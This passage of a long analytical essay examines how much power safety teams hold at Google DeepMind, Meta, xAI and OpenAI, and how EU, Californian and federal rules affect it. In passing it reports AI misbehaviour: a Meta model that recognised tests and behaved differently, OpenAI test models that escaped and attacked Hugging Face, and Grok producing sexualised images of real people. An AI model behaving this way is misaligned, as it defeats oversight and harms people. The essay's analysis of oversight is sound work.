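Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the same gap. Testers compare a new model with a list of critical capability levels, such as being able to give people with modest resources enough help with a biological weapon to cause severe harm. The company sets an alert threshold below each level to leave a margin for error. If a model reaches a critical level, staff must add safeguards, test them and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company can release the model only after "the appropriate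 governance function" agrees.

Somebody at Google therefore has blocking power, but the framework doesn't name the person or committee. The February 2025 version did name DeepMind's two councils among the bodies that would approve the response to an alert. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement.

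The framework also lets Google take its competitors' safeguards into account. If Gemini could help with cyberattacks and a rival was already selling an equally capable model with weaker filters, Google could reason that releasing Gemini would add little danger. That would weaken the case of a Google researcher who wanted to wait. Google can also keep developing a model that has reached a critical level as long as it judges the security around the model adequate, whereas OpenAI's framework requires a halt at its Critical threshold.

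### How safety researchers win arguments at DeepMind

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded on 4 December 2025 that his team's role is advisory, and that if Google CEO Sundar Pichai disagrees with a recommendation, Pichai's decision stands. When Shah thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agrees, she advises the people above her not to launch the model.

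Dragan's career is one of the closest matches at any AI company to Rosen's promotion pathway. She started as DeepMind's head of safety and by late 2025 was also helping lead post-training for Gemini, the stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. A safety specialist therefore helps run the work that safety researchers most want to change, though she cannot stop a release without persuading someone else.

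Younger researchers can also rise quickly. Neel Nanda was leading a DeepMind safety team at 26, according to Wiblin, but his post is in research and gives him no authority over launches.

Shah rejects the idea that his team needs a veto, because he thinks it assumes that safety staff and the company are adversaries. He suggests that outsiders think of the company as apathetic instead. Engineers must make a single version of Gemini meet perhaps a hundred requirements, including safety, speed, languages and following instructions, and a change that improves one can unexpectedly damage another. Managers who care about safety will therefore accept only a few safety changes at a time, and they favour proposals with exact instructions and an explanation of why the change will not harm anything else.

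Wiblin says the main difficulty for Shah's team used to be working out the ideal approach, and is now getting obviously useful measures adopted inside a complicated organisation. That calls for people who can write production code and know whom to ask.

On this account, safeguards that need little computation and don't delay a launch have the best chance of being adopted. In January 2026 Shah, Nanda and several colleagues published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, about small detectors that read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. The researchers reported that their findings had informed the probes Google uses in Gemini. This counts fully as influence because the team's work changed the product, though it didn't require anyone to give up a launch date.

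Shah said that executives want to release a finished model to customers as soon as possible, and that his team can push back for more time only up to a point. He would rather not tie dangerous-capability tests to each launch, because the deadline gives people a reason to make the tests short. He would instead rely on recent tests of an earlier model and a wide safety margin. With invented numbers, if a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and the alert threshold is 60, a previous model's score of 40 would justify releasing a slightly better one.

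This protects testers from the pressure that OpenAI's staff described in 2025, but it fails if a new model improves by much more than expected. Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability was above the trend, is a reason to doubt this approach. The April 2026 framework is more cautious than Shah's proposal because it requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. Staff can rely on earlier results for later versions that have not improved much.

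Shah also said that before every launch, DeepMind tests whether a model will do things such as help write a suicide note, and that it will not launch if the results are bad enough. He was speaking for himself, not for Google, though someone in his job depends on good relations with the executives he advises. His account is most convincing where it is unflattering, as when he concedes that Pichai can overrule everyone on his team. It does not address what happens when the right measure is expensive and the decision-maker understands the evidence.

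### Releases that Google stopped, paused or delivered late

The best-documented refusals at Google came from a different team, Responsible Innovation (RESIN), which checked projects against the company's published AI principles. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that RESIN stopped the release of image generators and voice-synthesis systems that people could have used to make deepfakes. Most product teams did not have to consult RESIN. Its staff of about 30 still carried out more than 500 reviews in a year, according to BTW Media.

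RESIN's safety staff changed what Google released, even though they had no general right of veto. The effect did not last for image generators, which Google now sells. In 2022 the company moved RESIN into the compliance unit of its global affairs division. When RESIN's leader, Jen Gennai, left the team around the start of 2024, Google transferred about 90% of the staff to a division that fights abuse of its services.

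Google has also reversed itself after a release. In February 2024 it paused Gemini's generation of images of people after the feature produced historically inaccurate pictures and caused a political row, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. Public ridicule is enough to explain that decision, and it is not known whether anyone inside Google had warned about the images beforehand.

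Outside critics had less success with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report. About 60 British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit, but Google said it was keeping its commitments. Shah trusts Google's written promises more than its rivals' because its lawyers and managers are reluctant to make any. Shah may be right about the framework, but this dispute shows that people can still disagree about whether a company has kept a cautious promise.

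A model's delay is, by itself, weak evidence that a safety team influenced its release. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and several top researchers had left for competitors. Technical problems and staff departures could explain such a delay even if no one had raised a safety objection.

### The changes of August 2026

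Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced on 5 August that Hassabis would hand over DeepMind's daily operations and move to an advisory role. DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took charge of the unit and reports to Pichai, but Google did not appoint a new chief executive for it. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that Google was gradually absorbing DeepMind and that power was shifting from London to California.

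Three weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs, the division that runs lobbying and public policy. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), the team tests whether Google's models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and leave them knowing less about what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups instead, but managers refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that staff feared it would be harder to identify risks in new models.

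Google had argued the opposite in April 2024, when it said in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving other responsible-AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". OpenAI gave much the same reason for merging safety with research in July 2026, weeks before Google moved its testers away.

One advantage of the new arrangement is that the testers no longer answer to the people who build Gemini. NASA separated its technical authorities from its programmes for the same reason. But the testers now report to global affairs, whose lobbyists have to persuade governments that Google's models are safe, so a bad result on biological weapons would be awkward there too. NASA's headquarters safety office was also separate from the shuttle programme, but still depended on it for information. The testers' continued access to unreleased models probably matters more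 than which department they report to.

The timing fits the suspicion that safety staff at DeepMind depended on a founder's protection, but it is weak evidence. Google may have planned the move before Hassabis stepped back, and as far as is publicly known, the move concerned the responsibility team and not Shah's alignment researchers. Those researchers have had senior sponsors and a former head of safety in an important technical post. The amount of compute they control is not public.

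### Meta's risk reviewers

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who later ran OpenAI's Preparedness team, was an early leader of Meta's Responsible AI team. The journalist Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2021 that the team concentrated on bias in algorithms, while managers dropped changes that might have reduced polarisation when those changes also made people use Facebook less. According to Business Insider, the team had little autonomy, and layoffs in 2023 greatly reduced it. Meta dissolved the team that November and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. The company said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI.

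A larger group of employees, Meta's risk reviewers, had more formal power. For years, product teams could not launch a feature until these human reviewers had assessed its risks to privacy and to users. The reviews existed partly because of a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, so the reviewers' power to block launches came partly from outside the company.

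In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Human reviewers would no longer check each project by default. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still have people review new and complex issues. According to the documents, Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people.

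Some automation is reasonable, since a reviewer who spends the day on trivial changes has less time for dangerous ones. But the product team describes its own project, so if its engineers do not realise that a feature could help adults to contact children, they will not mention it in the questionnaire, and the case may never reach someone who would have noticed the risk. That October, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automated checks had replaced much of the manual work.

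Approval by people with the right titles does not guarantee a sound decision either. In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Lawyers, policy staff, engineers and the company's chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken, and removed them after Reuters asked. Someone inside Meta may have objected earlier, and may have leaked the document for that reason, but there is no public record of this.

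Meta reorganised its AI work in June 2025 as Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who had founded the data company Scale AI. Summer Yue, who had also worked at Scale, led the division's alignment staff in early 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta as one of twelve developers with a published safety policy. The February 2025 version of Meta's policy promised to withhold a model that senior managers judged to pose a high risk of a biological, chemical or cyber catastrophe, and to stop developing one they judged to pose a critical risk.

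The release of Meta's Muse Spark model in April 2026 shows how the new division handled a warning. Before the launch, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that the model recognised tests as tests more often than any other it had examined. Meta's staff investigated and found some sign that this affected the model's behaviour in a small number of alignment tests. They concluded, perhaps rightly, that this was no reason to withhold the model. Meta gave the evaluators access, considered their finding and published it, but still launched the model. There is no public record of which Meta employees could have decided otherwise or what Yue's team recommended.

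### xAI's very small safety team

The reported figure for xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is two or three safety staff. That probably leaves out people who do safety work under other titles, but a team of that size could hardly test each new model thoroughly, whatever its status within the company. CNN reported in January 2026 that three employees who had worked on safety, including the head of product safety, had left within a few weeks. A source told CNN that Musk had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok.

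The next month, former employees gave The Verge a harsher account. One called safety "a dead org" at xAI, and another said Musk was trying to make the model more unhinged because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. These sources were anonymous and had left during a wave of departures, so they may have had grievances. But their account fits the departures CNN reported and xAI's marketing of Grok as a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals.

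Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job at xAI, not the job of a powerless department set up to reassure outsiders. He has a point about powerless departments, and several of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed might have agreed. But the nuclear navy, where safety really is everyone's job, also has an office with the authority to enforce it. At NASA, any employee could on paper halt an operation, but nobody did during Columbia's last flight.

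The Grok episode that winter suggests that nobody at xAI had effective authority to stop a harmful feature. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and some of children. On 9 January the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Within a week, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations, the company said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The order of events suggests that outside pressure caused the change.

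xAI had some safety rules on paper. Its August 2025 framework set numerical conditions for release, which most companies avoid. One was that a model should lie in fewer than half of the cases in an honesty test called MASK. A fixed limit helps a tester, who can point to a number instead of arguing from judgement, but this one would pass a model that lied 49 times in 100. The company had released Grok 4 a month earlier without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it for that. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI since 2023 and said that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. An outside adviser can give the staff expert support, but has no authority over a release.

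A leader's concern about AI helps a safety team only if it extends to the risks the team works on. Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he feared what Google might do with AI, and in 2023 he signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But he seems to think the main danger is a dishonest or politically biased AI, and that many of the limits safety staff normally add are part of that problem. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the three people who left before January had asked for limits on editing photographs, or what answer they got.

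## Laws and outside bodies that give safety staff authority

A chief executive who can create a safety team can usually dissolve it too, as OpenAI did with Superalignment ten months after announcing it. The US Congress took that power from the military service chiefs in 1986, when it wrote a four-star post and a budget for special operations into law. No legislature has done as much for safety staff at AI companies, though European and Californian rules now affect who does safety work and how much legal protection they have. Two state attorneys general have also secured the powers of a safety committee on OpenAI's board, and outside researchers have begun assessing models from inside the company.

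### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models are powerful enough to create "systemic risk", such as widespread harm to public health or security. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to meet those duties. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may choose another. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

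The Code's eighth commitment divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs.

| Job | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Oversee how the company manages risk | A board committee or an independent body |
| Own the risk and manage it | Executives who run research or products |
| Monitor the risk and carry out assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or products |
| Check that the whole system works | An internal auditor or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

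The Code suggests the title "Chief Risk Officer" for the executive who monitors risk. That person "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities". Jared Kaplan could not have filled this post at Anthropic in late 2024, because he enforced its safety policy while also serving as its chief science officer. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, could not fill it either. The Code presumes that a company with these four jobs has met the requirement, but it also allows other arrangements that suit a company's structure.

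Signatories must also ensure that the people in these jobs get appropriate staff, money, information and compute. No other rule on AI companies described here mentions compute for safety work. But the Code does not say how much is appropriate. OpenAI's 2023 promise to Superalignment did give a number, but nobody could enforce it. To prove a breach, the regulator that enforces the Code would probably need to know what the testers had asked for and what they could not do without it.

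The last part of the commitment concerns "a healthy risk culture". The Code lists signs of one, such as staff who can challenge decisions and who say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Another sign is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about systemic risk. The Code counts demotion and "negative evaluations" as retaliation, so this sign covers the reviews that decide promotions. But these signs are only examples, and a company could use other evidence to argue that its culture is healthy.

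The European Commission enforces the Act through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and order recalls. Signatories must give the office an unredacted safety report by the time they put a model on the market, or within 15 business days if the office agrees to a delay. They must also keep track of their key decisions about systemic risk and give the office this information on request. These records could show that a tester objected and how executives responded, which outsiders have almost never been able to see. Even if the records are never made public, a manager who overrules a tester now has to consider that a regulator might read them.

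None of this gives the risk executive a veto. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the eighth commitment does not specify who decides when the risk executive and the head of research disagree. A chief risk officer with rank, staff and compute could therefore still be overruled, as NASA's chief engineer and head of safety were before the shuttle launch of July 2006.

### California's SB 53

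California's governor signed SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover, among other things, "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" and how the company weighs risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it widely inside the company.

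A company has to publish how it makes these decisions and then follow that process. The law is much less specific than the European Code about who should hold which job. A company could probably comply by publishing a framework under which the chief executive decides everything after reading a report. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for a company the size of Anthropic. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might cost it more in lost customers and lawsuits.

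The law does more for individual employees. It bars developers from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, whether they report it to state or federal authorities or to a manager who can deal with it. Contracts cannot forbid such reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates on what has been done about their report, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. A tester at one of these companies can therefore use the channel to get a warning to the board if a manager ignores it.

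Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the Act a step forward, partly because it requires a secure reporting channel and makes companies post employees' rights in the workplace, but finds its protections inadequate. The Act's special protection covers only employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents, so Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic and did not work on safety, would probably have had only California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking. To get that special protection, a tester at OpenAI who thought GPT-6.1 Astra misled programmers would also have had to connect that fault to a possible catastrophe or to a breach of the Act.

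### A second framework for regulators

Companies can respond to a law that enforces their promises by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, in addition to its older Preparedness Framework, to satisfy SB 53 and the European Code. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, compared the two documents and found the new one narrower and weaker.

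The critics found that the newer document omits the halt at the Critical threshold and the Safety Advisory Group's defined role in judging threats and safeguards. It also deals mostly with models that OpenAI releases to the public. OpenAI commits to working with outside testers in the older document, but in the newer one it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI risks a penalty in California if it breaks the newer framework, so its most enforceable promises are weaker than those in the older document. Nathan Calvin made a similar complaint about Anthropic's compliance document.

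OpenAI did not abandon the Preparedness Framework, however, and Not For Private Gain accepts that the company was acting on it when it paused some training in August. A company's lawyers also have good reason to keep it from promising anything its engineers might fail to do. The result may be a shorter list of promises that the company keeps. A tester who wants to cite a rule in an argument might prefer that to a longer list that executives can rewrite at will.

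Compliance work may also raise the rank of the people who do it. Hickson and colleagues' theory would predict this, because possible fines are a new uncertainty for the company to cope with. But those people could be lawyers and policy staff, who know what a regulator will accept, while the testers who know what a model can do gain no rank. The European Code guards against this better than SB 53 because it requires companies to give resources to the people responsible for the risk as well as to produce documents.

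### The safety committee on OpenAI's board

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to block releases at any AI company. In 2024 The Decoder listed four members: the chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora; the retired general Paul Nakasone; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Senior managers were to brief the committee on the safety of major models, and the committee and the full board could together delay a release. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman had also been a member but stepped down in 2024.

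The committee's position became uncertain when OpenAI set out to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit foundation would keep some control over it. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, and in October 2025 they agreed not to if OpenAI met a list of conditions.

The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) keeps OpenAI's safety committee inside the nonprofit and gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The Delaware conditions, reprinted in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, let the committee require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee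 can therefore act on a danger that the company's framework does not cover, such as deception.

The conditions also separate the chair, Kolter, from the business by having him sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least one more director had to sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year, and OpenAI must warn the state's attorney general before significantly changing its governance. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. Altman could not remove this committee without breaking an agreement with two states.

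Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay". He said its requests for more data had delayed a model many other times without any formal demand, and that nobody had pushed back. Before testifying, in November 2025, he would not tell a reporter whether the committee had ever held back a model, because its proceedings are confidential.

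Kolter's testimony is unusually good evidence that a safety body changed the timing of releases, because he gave it in court and OpenAI's managers could have contradicted it. But he did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. If each delay lasted a few days, executives had little reason to resist, and their cooperation is weak evidence of what they would do if the committee wanted to cancel a product. There is no public information on whether the committee played any part in the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

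The committee's main weakness is that it depends on OpenAI's managers for information, much as NASA's headquarters safety office depended on the shuttle programme. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, Kolter was still the only director who did not sit on both boards. The evidence from banks in favour of reporting to the board may not apply to a board made up largely of the company's own directors.

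The attack on Hugging Face shows what the committee can miss. According to Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures, staff linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. After the models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise that they were responsible. It is not known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

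A right to stop releases could not have prevented this attack, because the models did the damage before OpenAI had released them. The committee's right of approval over safety might also cover tests and training, but OpenAI has not published how it interprets that right. In late June, the staff who saw the strange activity were best placed to warn the committee. None of them could stop a release or expect promotion to a committee of outside directors, so the committee's power helps them only if their warnings reach it.

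### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Embedded assessors could supply some of that information. These are independent researchers who work inside a company and examine its unreleased models, internal tests and records. Altman promised on 12 September 2026 to give them "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September, recommended that assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months and a clear way to escalate disputes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's seven principles for assessors included time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it.

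OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November. The table uses the organisations' own statements and OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
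| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests catch deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December; no payment; one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

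The assessors see far more than ordinary outside testers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes their access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, to the models' unedited reasoning, and to many records of past training and tests. But OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

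Their right to publish has similar limits. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations can say publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement.

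For OpenAI's own safety staff, the most important terms are those on talking to Apollo's assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. A tester with a worrying result therefore cannot bypass a manager by going to the assessors privately. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

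OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Some of the limits also protect information that could help attackers or competitors. But Anthropic faces the same risks and still agreed to give METR employee-like access.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose capable assessors, but he thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's part is close to contract work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers also worry that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

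None of the published terms gives an assessor the power to stop training or a release. The pilot's most useful feature may be its link to the board. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can raise disputes with it directly, so the people with blocking power will have a rare source of evidence that OpenAI's managers did not select. This could strengthen a tester's position if Transluce reaches the same conclusion. It could also weaken the safety team if executives start to treat the outsiders' approval as the only one that matters.

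### The withdrawal order of June 2026

That summer, the US government showed that it could stop a model without the agreement of anyone inside the company. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

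The withdrawal lasted 19 days and affected products that customers were already using, which no safety team described here has achieved on its own authority. During that time, the models stayed offline whether or not Anthropic's safety staff thought the safeguards were good enough. The order also gave those staff no vote on the next launch, even if they had argued against this one. By contrast, Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Mythos depended on people inside the company judging the model too dangerous to sell.

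Government power of this kind could still raise the standing of safety staff. An executive who fears losing a product for three weeks has a reason to ask the testers before launch what officials might object to. The European Commission's power to recall models could have the same effect. But the testers can answer only if they know what evidence would satisfy the officials. An executive order in June 2026 asked companies for voluntary early access to their models and stated that it did not require licensing, yet an October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about how the testing framework worked. While the standard stays secret, a company that wants to keep its models on sale may get more help from a lobbyist who knows the officials than from its own safety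 researchers.
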